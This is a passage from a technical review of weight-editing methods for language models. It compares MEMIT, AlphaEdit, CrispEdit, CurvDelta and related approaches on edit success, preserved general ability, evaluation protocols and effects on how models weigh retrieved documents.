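| GPT-J | *BetaEdit* | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

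On Llama 3 and Qwen3, MEMIT's soft penalty remained effective through more edits than AlphaEdit's hard constraint, and *BetaEdit* remained effective through more than either. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT, so leakage doesn't determine the outcome in every model. After 10,000 zsRE edits on Llama 3, MEMIT still scored 93.2%, close to *BetaEdit*'s 96.6%, while AlphaEdit had collapsed.

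Llama 3 kept most of its general performance with *BetaEdit*. Its MMLU score was 60.1% after 300 CounterFact edits and 57.4% after 10,000. Accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell more, from 21.8% to 10.2%, on a strict test that requires the correct answer to be the model's top choice.

Removing the leakage penalty reduced efficacy on Llama 3 to zero by 5,000 CounterFact edits, and so did leaving earlier edits out of the projection. The second result is puzzling because MEMIT, which has no projection, still reached 87.1% at that point. The two may have used different values of λ, since the *BetaEdit* experiments varied it between 0 and 10,000 and MEMIT ran with 15,000. Running *BetaEdit* without any projection, with λ tuned separately, would show whether the projection helps. There is some evidence that it does, since MEMIT and two related methods all kept working for 10,000 edits when a projection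 covering earlier edits was added.

*BetaEdit* tested whether smaller updates could have achieved the same in MEMIT by doubling λ and, separately, by replacing the earlier edits' keys with keys from randomly chosen edits. Both changes slowed the growth of the weights somewhat but made the edits less successful. The directions the method protects therefore seem to matter, not just how strongly it restrains the update.

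The method relies on each edit having a fairly distinct key. When *BetaEdit* attached its edits to the last token of the prompt instead of the subject's last token, efficacy on Llama 3 was only 54.7% after 300 edits, and the model had broken down by 2,000. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so the edits require different outputs for nearly the same key. Several corrections to one subject, or to the translation of "yards", could cause the same problem.

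### Protection depends on the sampled text

According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), AlphaEdit's projection is only approximate because the sample is finite. The kind of text in the sample also matters, as it does for ROME.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, show how completely these methods depend on C. They consider an editor that minimises the weighted disturbance

tr(GΔCΔᵀ) subject to ΔK₁ = R,

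where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and G specifies how much a change in each output direction matters. If C has an inverse and the edited keys are independent, the best update is

Δ = R(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹,

whatever G is. For a single edit, this is ROME's formula. G drops out because the constraint already fixes the change in every output direction, which leaves only the choice of input directions, and that choice depends on C. MEMIT and AlphaEdit don't contain G in the first place. For given edits and settings, two samples of text with the same C therefore produce exactly the same update, however different the texts are. (G can matter if the edit need not hold exactly, or if the importance of a weight doesn't separate into an input part and an output part.)

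The usual sample is Wikipedia, which contains little program code or step-by-step arithmetic. Kwon and colleagues tested how much this matters on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, whose original training text is public. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits at once with MEMIT, computing C from Wikipedia, from a reproduction of the model's original training mix (95.4% web pages and 0.1% Wikipedia), or from text the model had generated. HumanEval tests whether code written by the model runs correctly.

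| Source of C | Efficacy (%) | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 77.3 | 39.0 |
| Wikipedia | 82.9 | 35.1 | 14.0 |
| Original training mix | 78.7 | 48.5 | 23.7 |
| Model's own text | 76.7 | 48.3 | 26.8 |

Both alternatives to Wikipedia preserved more of the network's mathematics and coding ability, but the edits were also less successful, so some of the benefit may come from weaker edits.

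As a remedy, Kwon and colleagues propose Moir, which computes C from text the model generates itself. They generate 100,000 texts, each starting with a single token chosen at random from the vocabulary and continuing for up to 256 tokens. This takes about two hours per model and requires no access to its training data. Without the random first token, more than half of OLMo-2's texts began with the same chat marker, and many continued as stock replies. Kwon and colleagues argue that self-generated text, unlike the original training mix, also reflects changes made by later training, such as training to follow instructions.

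The largest differences appeared when they edited Qwen3-8B with AlphaEdit.

| Edits | Source of C | Efficacy (%) | Neighbouring subjects correct (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 73.0 | 88.2 | 62.2 |
| 2,000, one at a time | Wikipedia | 95.6 | 67.9 | 63.7 | 55.4 | 30.4 |
| 2,000, one at a time | Model's own text | 94.7 | 49.8 | 68.4 | 80.6 | 51.2 |
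| 10,000 at once | Wikipedia | 62.0 | 59.1 | 48.9 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 at once | Model's own text | 47.4 | 61.9 | 66.1 | 75.9 | 50.0 |

The 2,000 successive edits are the better test because efficacy was almost the same with both sources. Mathematics and coding suffered much less with the model's own text, which is strong evidence that the choice of sample itself matters. But far fewer neighbouring facts stayed correct with that text. Wikipedia text probably protects the directions that encyclopedic facts use, so replacing it moves some of the damage onto those facts. Combining both kinds of text in the sample might give a better balance.

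The pattern does not hold for every model. In OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the two sources gave GSM8K scores within about a point of each other, and close to the original levels, after 20,000 AlphaEdit edits at once. However, few of those edits worked, and efficacy with Wikipedia keys was 24.9% in OLMo-2 and 38.6% in Llama 3.1. Kwon and colleagues chose the cut-off separately for each model, from values between 0.0005 and 0.02, so a stricter projection could explain both why the scores changed little and why so few edits worked.

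A better sample doesn't prevent collapse under MEMIT either. After 5,000 edits at once, Llama 3.1 scored 0.1% or less on GSM8K, whichever source the sample came from.

*MuEdit* reports a related benefit from matching the sample to the task, such as using program code when editing answers about code. Replacing Wikipedia with task-specific text raised AlphaEdit's score from 0.62 to 0.70 on one measure and from 0.80 to 0.88 on another.

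For Raunak and Menezes's translation model, this suggests changing the kind of sentences in the sample, since a larger sample did not help. Moir's recipe would need some adaptation, because the edited matrix is in the encoder, which processes English source sentences, while the model generates German. The sample would have to come from English text like the text people submit for translation.

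## Can later layers show which changes matter?

Later layers determine whether a change in one layer's output alters the model's predictions. Editing methods that take this into account have preserved general performance well in several tests, although simpler methods have sometimes done equally well.

A constraint on only the edited layer, such as AlphaEdit's projection, treats output changes of the same size alike, so it blocks some harmless changes and allows some harmful ones. Raunak and Menezes proposed adding constraints from the downstream layers, but this proposal is untested.

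One way to find out which changes matter is to compare the model's final predictions before and after the edit and penalise the difference. This accounts for every later layer but requires running the whole model many times. The other way is to estimate the curvature in advance, which is how fast the loss on the data to be preserved rises as the weights move in a given direction. The edit can then use directions of low curvature.

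### Training a model to tolerate edits

Sinitsin and colleagues penalise changes in the final output before anyone has found an error to correct. Their method, Editable Training, adds two terms to the ordinary training loss:

L_base + c_edit L_edit + c_loc L_loc.

- L_base is the ordinary loss on the task.
- L_edit is positive if a trial edit has not succeeded within a fixed number of gradient steps.
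- L_loc is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the trial edit, averaged over other inputs.

The constants c_edit and c_loc set how much each term counts. In the image experiments, a trial edit assigns a random label to a training image and takes up to ten gradient steps towards that label. Training then adjusts the pre-edit weights so that the next edit will do less harm.

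This requires differentiating through the edit. If the editor takes one step of size α on an edit loss l, it turns the weights θ into θ′ = θ − α∇l(θ). For any loss L measured after the edit, the gradient with respect to the original weights is

(I − αH)∇L(θ′),

where H contains the second derivatives of l at θ. An edit of several steps adds one such factor per step. The matrix H accounts for the fact that different starting weights would also have led to a different edit.

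Sinitsin and colleagues tested the method on German-to-English translation, editing only the decoder's last layer. They counted an edit as successful if it made the desired translation more probable than each of up to 32 alternatives, and every edit succeeded.

| Training | Editor's step size | BLEU before editing | BLEU drawdown | Average steps per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.001 | 34.77 | 0.76 | 2.35 |
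| Editable | 0.001 | 34.80 | 0.35 | 3.07 |
| Editable | 0.0003 | 34.81 | 0.17 | 5.5 |

Editable Training more than halved the drawdown at the same step size without lowering the initial BLEU score. The drawdown fell further, to 0.17, with smaller steps. Smaller steps might also have helped the ordinary model, but the study doesn't report that combination.

These edits were probably easier than correcting "yards", because the desired translations were sampled from an ordinarily trained model's predictions, so the model already gave them some probability. The experiment also didn't check whether a correction carried over to similar sentences. With images, corrections usually did carry over. After an edit to one photograph, the most similar test photograph received the new label about 86% of the time.

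Preparing a model for edits can also make it worse before anyone edits it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best ordinary editor had a drawdown of 1.77 percentage points. Editable Training reduced this to 0.86 while leaving the initial error rate at 6.3%. A stronger locality term reduced drawdown to 0.65 but raised the initial error rate to 7.19%. Training also took about 2.5 times as long.

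For large networks, Sinitsin and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model instead of training one from scratch. They then corrected errors on photographs that image classifiers are especially likely to misclassify. The average drawdown was 4.54 points for the original network and 0.15 for the best of the networks prepared for editing. Part of this improvement came from the fine-tuning itself, since a network fine-tuned without the editing terms had a drawdown of 1.62.

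### Preserving the probabilities of other words

*KLOD* needs no preparation because it penalises output changes during the edit. It starts from the observation that cross-entropy, the usual loss for fine-tuning, depends only on the probability of the target word, so it doesn't constrain how the remaining probability is divided among the other words.

For example, suppose a model gives "Yards" a probability of 10%, "Meter" 60% and "Fuß" 30%. One edit changes these to 85%, 10% and 5%, and another changes them to 85%, 5% and 10%. Both edits give the same cross-entropy, but the first keeps "Meter" twice as probable as "Fuß", while the second reverses their order.

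*KLOD* combines three terms:

1. A target term raises the new answer's probability and becomes zero once each of its tokens reaches a threshold, normally 85%.
2. A non-target term removes the target token from the predictions, rescales the other probabilities to add up to one, and penalises their KL divergence from the original model's. In the example, it is zero for the first edit and 0.23 for the second.
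3. A prefix term penalises any change in the predictions for the earlier words of the prompt, where nothing needs correcting.

Leaving out the target token matters because a penalty on the full distribution would oppose the edit itself.

The experiments fine-tuned one feed-forward matrix on 3,000 facts together, in shuffled batches. The table compares this with ordinary cross-entropy training of the same matrix. General performance is the average score on five tasks, including translation.

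| Model and dataset | Method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase success (%) | Locality (%) | General performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | Cross-entropy | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | *KLOD* | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, zsRE | Cross-entropy | 99.9 | 89.2 | 51.2 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, zsRE | *KLOD* | 99.9 | 86.9 | 86.5 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CounterFact | Cross-entropy | 99.6 | 55.2 | 8.1 | 50.1 |
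| Qwen2.5 7B, CounterFact | *KLOD* | 99.6 | 68.1 | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, zsRE | Cross-entropy | 99.9 | 88.6 | 68.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, zsRE | *KLOD* | 99.9 | 87.9 | 78.5 | 56.8 |

The unedited models scored 62.1 (Llama) and 54.8 (Qwen) for general performance. Locality improved in all four cases, but general performance improved substantially only for Llama on CounterFact. In the two zsRE cases, editing with cross-entropy had not measurably reduced general performance, so there was no measurable loss to recover.

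For Llama on CounterFact, either penalty term alone was enough to protect general performance, while locality depended mostly on the non-target term. Without the non-target term, locality fell to 9.2%, but general performance stayed at 60.8. Without the prefix term, locality was 41.3% and general performance was 60.7. General performance fell only when both terms were removed, to 44.2.

The threshold trades off paraphrase success against locality. Raising it from 85% to nearly 100% increased paraphrase success for Llama on CounterFact from 47.4% to 62.4% but reduced locality from 44.8% to 19.5%. Without either penalty, the target term gave a locality of only 2.0%, so the benefit doesn't come simply from stopping the edit earlier. On zsRE, locality was still around 60% after 150,000 edits, compared with roughly 30% for cross-entropy.

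*KLOD* compares predictions only on the text of the edits themselves, which is a weakness when making a single correction. Three thousand prompts provide a varied sample, but correcting "yards" in "I live 10 yards away from here" would provide only one sentence, so ordinary sentences would probably have to be added to the comparison.

### Estimating the damage from curvature

Curvature lets us estimate the damage without running the edited model. Suppose an edit adds Δ to a weight matrix, so the layer's output for a key k changes by Δk. Let g be the gradient of the next token's log-probability with respect to this output, computed by backpropagating through all the later layers. For a small edit, the log-probability changes by about gᵀΔk.

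The KL divergence between the original and edited predictions is zero before the edit and can't be negative, so it has no first-order term. To second order, it is

damage ≈ ½ E[(gᵀΔk)²],

where E is the average over the texts to preserve, with each next token drawn from the original model's predictions. The square can also be written as tr(Δᵀ(ggᵀ)Δ(kkᵀ)).

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) simplifies this by treating ggᵀ and kkᵀ as statistically independent. The average of their product is then the product of their averages:

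damage ≈ ½ tr(ΔᵀSΔA), with S = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[kkᵀ].

A is the key covariance C divided by the number of keys. S measures how strongly the predictions respond to each direction in the layer's output. If S is the identity matrix, the formula gives half the average disturbance per key. Layer-level constraints therefore correspond to assuming that later layers respond equally to every output direction.

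The approximation also uses much less memory. An edited matrix in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, so its exact curvature matrix would have about 3.4 quadrillion entries, while A and S together have about 222 million.

### An output that later layers ignore

In the earlier example with two inputs, four of the five stored keys were (1,0) and the other was (0,1), so A has diagonal entries 0.8 and 0.2. The update (0.2, 0.8) raised the output for (1,1) by 1 and caused a total disturbance of 0.8.

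Suppose the layer also has a second output that later layers ignore, so S has diagonal entries 1 and 0. If the edit also adds (3,3) to the second output's weights, that output changes by 3 for every stored key, and the total disturbance rises from 0.8 to 45.8. But the K-FAC estimate stays at ½(0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64) = 0.08, because the second output doesn't affect the predictions.

Harmless changes of this kind can't correct anything either, because the correction must also pass through the later layers. An editor benefits more from outputs that rarely matter for ordinary text but matter for the edited prompt. Suppose the second diagonal entry of S is 0.01, and the model gives the new answer if the two outputs for the edited key rise by a total of 1. A layer-level method would raise each by 0.5, for an estimated damage of 0.020. Using S, the best edit raises the first by 0.01 and the second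 by 0.99, for an estimated damage of 0.0008.

This advantage disappears if the edit must produce a fixed value v∗ exactly. Kwon and colleagues proved that a weighting of output directions, such as S, then has no effect on the resulting edit. Adding S to Raunak and Menezes's formula would therefore change nothing unless the method could choose among several values that all produce "Yards".

S could still help explain their results. For a rank-one update Λuᵀ, the formula separates into

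damage ≈ ½(ΛᵀSΛ)(uᵀAu).

The first bracket measures how strongly later layers respond to the edit's output direction, and the second measures how strongly ordinary sentences activate its input direction. Computing both for the four translation edits might show why one lowered the BLEU score by 15.5 points and another by only 1.7.

### One importance score for each weight

A version of the curvature estimate that needs less computation gives each weight an importance score, the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method from continual learning, penalises the squared change in each weight, multiplied by this score. Sinitsin and colleagues added this penalty to their best ordinary editor on CIFAR-10. Drawdown fell from 1.77 to 1.24 points, compared with 0.86 for Editable Training.

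*KLOD* and Editable Training can detect any change in the predictions they examine, but scores for individual weights don't capture how the weights act together. Suppose again that 99 stored keys are (1,1) and one is (1,−1). If the weights have equal scores, the updates (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) receive the same penalty, but the first leaves the 99 common outputs unchanged, while the second raises each of them by 1.

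*FisherEdit* uses such scores in a MEMIT-style formula, in place of the penalty on the sampled keys. Because each output has its own set of scores, the formula has to be solved separately for each row of the matrix. Although the method adds information from all the later layers, its gains over AlphaEdit on CounterFact were modest. In Llama 3 8B, paraphrase success rose from 90.2% to 90.9%, and the share of neighbouring facts left intact rose from 73.3% to 75.7%. In Qwen2.5 7B, paraphrase success rose from 64.2% to 71.1%, but the score for neighbouring facts hardly changed.

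*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports a larger difference. In GPT-2, edits that ignored curvature changed the predictions for other tokens 10.6 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as edits that took it into account. Both kinds used the same rule to decide when to apply an edit. However, they acted only on prompts that mentioned the subject and didn't change the stored weights, so the result doesn't show how much accounting for curvature would improve a permanent edit.

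### CrispEdit

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses the full K-FAC formula. It seeks weights that minimise the loss on the edits while keeping the change in the capability loss below a small limit ε. The capability loss is the model's average loss on a sample of text that represents the abilities to preserve.

If training had found a minimum of the capability loss, an edit would cause no first-order change in that loss, and the damage would depend only on curvature. Large language models usually stop training before reaching a minimum. Ikram and colleagues therefore subtract the first-order part of the change and constrain the remainder, called a Bregman divergence. For next-token prediction, this is the KL divergence from the original predictions, so the K-FAC formula applies.

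The method then works as follows:

1. Compute A and S for each edited layer and find their eigenvectors. Pairing an output direction from S with an input direction from A gives one direction of change in the weights, whose curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.
2. Protect the pairs with the highest curvature, enough of them to make up a chosen share γ of the total.
3. Fine-tune on the edits. At each step, express the gradient in these directions, set the protected parts to zero, and pass the result to the optimiser.

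The edit loss depends only on the final answer, so fine-tuning can use whichever values produce that answer with little damage. Ikram and colleagues applied this method to five layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and computed A and S from Wikipedia text.

They also prove that, for a single layer, every change AlphaEdit's exact null space permits has zero curvature. If Δk = 0 for every sampled key, the layer's output stays the same, so the later layers receive the same input and the predictions can't change. Some changes with zero curvature fall outside the null space, as the ignored output in the example shows. A curvature constraint therefore permits at least as many changes as the null-space constraint, and often more.

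The proof covers exact null spaces, but in practice both methods use cut-offs. AlphaEdit's cut-off allows edits along an input direction that ordinary text uses very little, but CrispEdit could still protect that direction if later layers respond strongly to the edited layer's output. Neither approximate null space has to contain the other.

Ikram and colleagues tested the approximations in a small experiment where exact curvature could be computed. They trained LeNet-5, an early image classifier, to recognise handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, then fine-tuned it to recognise clothing. Restricting the gradient to directions of low exact curvature gave the best balance between learning clothing and remembering digits. K-FAC came fairly close, while projection based on the covariance of the layer's inputs did considerably worse. Learning a whole new task is much harder than correcting one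 answer, but the experiment compares input statistics with curvature fairly directly.

### Three thousand edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct

The main test inserted 3,000 zsRE facts. The edited models wrote free-form answers, and another language model judged whether the answers were correct. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase success (%) | MMLU (%) | IFEval (%) | GSM8K (%) |
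|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1 | 1.7 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 60.6 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.8 | 43.1 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Single-layer fine-tuning | 69.5 | 59.7 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

Comparing CrispEdit with ordinary fine-tuning gives the clearest evidence for the projection. Adding the projection raised the GSM8K score from 50.0% to 76.0% and efficacy from 46.8% to 80.5%. Models fine-tuned without it often failed edits because they could no longer finish an answer. One kept repeating "endangered species". This failure didn't show up in a test that supplied the correct preceding tokens, where both methods had an efficacy of 99.1%.

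However, preserving mathematical ability did not require curvature. Single-layer fine-tuning, the cross-entropy method from the *KLOD* comparison, scored 75.5% on GSM8K without any projection. CrispEdit made more successful edits, especially when the prompt was only the question, without the words "Please answer the question". With that prompt, its efficacy was 57.4%, compared with 25.2% for single-layer fine-tuning.

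Single-layer fine-tuning may not always preserve general performance so well. After 3,000 CounterFact edits, Ikram and colleagues still measured 74.0% on GSM8K, but *KLOD* reports that average general performance fell by about a third with the same method and model. The two studies used different collections of general tasks and may have trained different layers.

CrispEdit preserved neighbouring facts less well than it preserved performance on general benchmarks. On CounterFact, the share of neighbouring facts left intact fell from 89.4% to 55.2% with CrispEdit, and to 69.1% with AlphaEdit. The damage formula averages over ordinary text, where any particular neighbouring fact hardly ever appears, so an edit can overwrite such facts while adding little to the estimated damage.

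Ikram and colleagues also tried 10,000 zsRE edits. CrispEdit's efficacy was 77.4% and its GSM8K score was 71.0%, while AlphaEdit scored 0.3% and 0.0%. CrispEdit made the 3,000 zsRE edits in about four minutes, while AlphaEdit took more than seven hours.

### How far to trust the curvature estimate

Ikram and colleagues used only 200 examples per task, so the benchmark scores are imprecise. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. CrispEdit's apparent gain of 2.5 points on GSM8K is smaller than this error, so it doesn't show that editing improved the model. Small losses could also have gone unnoticed.

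The results also varied by model. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 3,000 zsRE edits left the GSM8K score unchanged but lowered MMLU from 61.9% to 57.8% and IFEval from 48.3% to 32.8%. A smaller model may have fewer directions that are safe to change.

The share of curvature to protect, γ, needs tuning. The 80.5% efficacy on zsRE came from γ = 0.7, the best of the seven values tried. With γ = 0.9, which the researchers used for their other two datasets, efficacy was 71.2%, and with γ = 0.99 it was 37.8%. On CounterFact, protecting too little was the greater danger, since γ = 0.5 reduced the GSM8K score to 43.5%.

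The sample of text for the capability loss can be small. With γ = 0.9, GSM8K accuracy was 57.5% with 10 samples and returned to the unedited level with 50. The largest samples slightly reduced efficacy. Someone still has to choose the text. Kwon and colleagues found that Wikipedia statistics can leave mathematics unprotected, so it is a little surprising that CrispEdit preserved it with the same kind of text.

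The formula makes three approximations. It describes small changes to the original weights, although thousands of edits may move the weights far from their original values. It treats a layer's inputs as independent of the gradients from later layers. It also treats the edited layers as independent of one another, so it can't predict damage that appears only when two layers change together.

In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared the K-FAC estimate with the real change in a model's predictions. They made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget facts about invented authors and measured the KL divergence on the facts it should keep. Across nine settings, the measured divergence was 0.8 million to 25 million times the estimate. It also far exceeded their theoretical upper bound, which holds only if the approximations are accurate. A constant scaling error can't explain the whole gap,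 because the ratio varied about thirtyfold.

The estimate still ranked the nine settings almost perfectly. Curvature therefore seems useful for choosing between directions, but the limit ε can't guarantee how much the model will change.

### Keeping the whole update in the safe directions

CurvDelta also corrects a flaw in how CrispEdit applies its projection. CrispEdit removes the protected directions from the gradient and then passes it to Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. This division can put protected directions back into the update. For example, if the only unprotected direction for two weights is (1, 0.1), the projected gradient points that way, but Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1).

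To prevent this, Xiao and colleagues build the projection into the update:

ΔW = P_out δ P_in.

Here δ is a matrix that the optimiser can change freely, while P_out and P_in remove the output and input directions with the largest eigenvalues. The update ΔW stays within the permitted space no matter how Adam changes δ. The method blocks a pair of directions if either one is protected, even if their combined curvature is low. This rules out some harmless changes but needs less memory and computation.

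In the forgetting experiment, the divergence on the facts to keep was 0.62 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.75 with CrispEdit and 0.15 with CurvDelta, so CrispEdit's projection did not reduce the change. The problem with Adam may be only a small part of the reason, because when Xiao and colleagues used CurvDelta's directions but projected the gradient instead of the update, the model's score on what it should remember fell by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

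They also compared low-curvature directions with the same number of random or high-curvature ones. At the highest learning rate, both alternatives did more harm to the model's remaining knowledge and removed less of the knowledge it was supposed to forget. This is good evidence that the choice of directions matters, not just their number.

CurvDelta has not been tested on individual factual corrections. The closest experiments trained models on 100,000 mathematics examples and measured how much general knowledge the models kept. Replay is a much simpler method that mixes some of the text to be preserved into the training data.

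| Method | Llama 2 7B: mathematics (%) | Llama 2 7B: general knowledge (%) | Gemma 3 1B: mathematics (%) | Gemma 3 1B: general knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.0 | 45.6 | 0.0 | 24.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.0 | 31.7 | 21.3 | 18.1 |
| Replay | 36.6 | 42.5 | 21.6 | 14.4 |
| CrispEdit | 36.0 | 36.9 | 19.0 | 23.4 |
| CurvDelta | 34.7 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 22.9 |

On Llama 2, replay learned slightly more mathematics and preserved slightly more general knowledge than CurvDelta. On Gemma, replay preserved less than ordinary fine-tuning did, while both curvature methods kept nearly all of the original knowledge. Replay and CurvDelta used the same 256 preservation texts. These may be enough to estimate which directions to avoid, but too few for a model to rehearse without memorising them.

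## Do constrained edits preserve abilities that were not measured?

Constrained edits do not necessarily preserve abilities that were not measured. In one test, 1,000 edits left a model's MMLU score unchanged but made the model worse at judging which documents to believe. Measured edit success can also be misleading, because the usual scoring method gives the model part of the correct answer. The case for protecting untested abilities is strongest for methods that keep edits outside the original weights, but these methods need extra components.

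### Giving the model part of the answer

Editing papers often measure success with teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the evaluator appends the correct answer to the question, runs the model once on the whole text and checks its prediction for each token of the answer. The model is therefore always given the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. The evaluator also ignores anything the model would have written after the answer.

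Suppose the correct translation is "Ich wohne 10 Yards von hier entfernt." A model that would have begun with "Ich möchte" is still given "Ich wohne 10" when it predicts "Yards". If it would then have repeated "Yards" forever, its score stays the same. Scoring tokens separately also overstates accuracy on whole answers. A model that gets each token of a five-token answer right 90% of the time scores 90%, but if its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right only 59% of the time.

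In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of testing whether an edit worked. They collected 19,249 ordinary quiz and search questions and edited models to correct their wrong answers, using a fresh copy of the model for each edit. Success averaged about 96% with the usual scoring. In their more realistic test, which later papers call WILD, the model receives an instruction with the question and writes until it stops, and another language model judges the answer. Six methods averaged 38.5% on this test with Llama 2 7B. Success also fell on the existing benchmark zsRE, from 95.6% to 43.8% across three models, so the new questions were not the main cause of the drop.

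The table shows the effect of each change on Llama 3 8B. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it. WISE stores edits in a side memory and sends each prompt to either that memory or the original weights.

| Scoring | Fine-tuning (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | WISE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Instruction added to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
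| Free generation, cut off at the correct length | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Another model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| The edited model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

The last step causes the largest drop for all four methods. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. This isn't clear evidence that the edits damaged the models, because the edits specified the answer but not where the text should end, and a model without chat training may keep writing past the answer even before it is edited.

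Locality scores, already a weak test of damage, have the same problem. After 1,000 successive WISE edits to Llama 3 8B, locality was 74.3% with the usual scoring and 10.4% with the realistic test.

The choice of test can even reverse a ranking. Ikram and colleagues included Adam-NSCL, a form of fine-tuning that avoids the input directions a layer uses most. After 3,000 zsRE edits, it beat AlphaEdit by 98.8% to 86.7% with teacher forcing but lost by 16.6% to 70.1% under WILD. (Raunak and Menezes's BLEU scores don't have this problem, since BLEU compares translations that the model wrote freely.)

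### Judging documents about facts nobody edited

Many systems give a language model documents from a search engine along with the user's question. If a document contradicts a fact stored in the model, the model's answer has to follow one or the other. Anand tested whether editing a model changes which one its answers follow for facts that nobody edited.

The main experiment made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It then tested 174 facts about other subjects, all of which the unedited model reliably knew. The model received each question with a short passage. One version of the passage agreed with the remembered answer. Three others asserted a different answer, as a genuine update, as a plain false claim, or with an unsupported appeal to authority. For each passage, Anand computed the margin

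log P(different answer) − log P(remembered answer),

which is positive if the model favours the different answer. The question, the passage and both answers stayed the same before and after editing, so any change in the margin came from the model.

After editing, the margins varied less from fact to fact. On the plain false claims, their standard deviation fell by 38% with MEMIT and by 36% with a cautious form of LoRA, which fine-tunes small matrices added to the original weight matrices. Less variation isn't necessarily harmful in itself. If decisions with large margins tend to be correct, a system could still answer only when the margin is large in either direction and leave the other questions to a person.

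Anand therefore sorted the decisions by the size of their margins and computed the error rate for the most confident decision, then for the two most confident, and so on. The average of these error rates is roughly the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). For example, suppose a model makes four decisions and gets one wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. If the wrong decision is the least confident, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and their average is 0.06. If it is the most confident, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is 0.52.

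Two kinds of control help separate the effect of editing from other causes. Repeating the evaluation without an edit reproduced the original results exactly, so the test itself did not cause the change. Anand also added random noise to the same layers, first in the same amount as an edit and then at five levels of severity, to see how much harm comes from damaging a model in general.

| Change to the model | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Increase in AURC |
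|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Noise the size of an edit | 62.50 | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| Most severe noise | 37.25 | 25.97 | 0.088 |
| Cautious LoRA | 62.75 | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50 | 30.70 | 0.164 |

MEMIT gives better evidence than the cautious LoRA that editing does something general damage does not. It raised AURC more than the most severe noise did, while changing perplexity and MMLU far less. Noise chosen to match or slightly exceed MEMIT's loss on MMLU also narrowed the margins much less than MEMIT did. The cautious LoRA is the most striking case because its MMLU score did not change, but its perplexity tripled, and noise that raised perplexity almost as much caused about four fifths as much harm.

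The exact match on MMLU is less precise than it looks. All the scores are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a test of 400 questions and a standard error of about 2.4 points. The number of correct answers stayed the same, but the model may have answered different questions correctly.

The LoRA made the model rely less on the passage for the typical fact, while MEMIT made it rely more on the passage. An average over facts could easily miss this kind of harm, since reliance rises for some facts and falls for others.

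In another test, a search system gave the model a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one for every question. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with the LoRA and to 45.4% with MEMIT. Real searches rarely return conflicting documents like these for every question, so the loss in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

Anand also reapplied MEMIT's changes one layer at a time. Changing any single layer altered the spread of the margins by at most 3%, but changing all five together narrowed it by 38%. CrispEdit's curvature estimate could miss such joint effects.

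The inserted facts themselves may cause the effect. CounterFact edits teach a model false statements, and learning a thousand of them might affect how it treats claims in general. The effect also appeared with zsRE, but the usual zsRE edits insert false answers too. Repeating the test with true updates, such as the recent changes to Wikipedia facts in WikiBigEdit, would show whether they do the same harm.

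### AlphaEdit's fall to chance

Anand's title includes the words "without costing it accuracy", but AlphaEdit scored 27.5% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. AlphaEdit had broken the model altogether, so Anand doesn't count its higher AURC as evidence about weighing documents. The title's claim is based on the cautious LoRA and, more loosely, on MEMIT. Even with the LoRA, the model kept its accuracy on MMLU but lost 12 points on the questions with retrieved documents.

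AlphaEdit's result also depended heavily on the order of the edits and the batch size, which most papers don't vary. Applying the same 1,000 edits in two other orders gave MMLU scores of 24.5% and 51.75%. Batches of 50 edits gave 22.75%, while batches of 200 gave 57.5%. The batch-size result agrees with earlier evidence that the number of separate operations matters as well as the number of facts.

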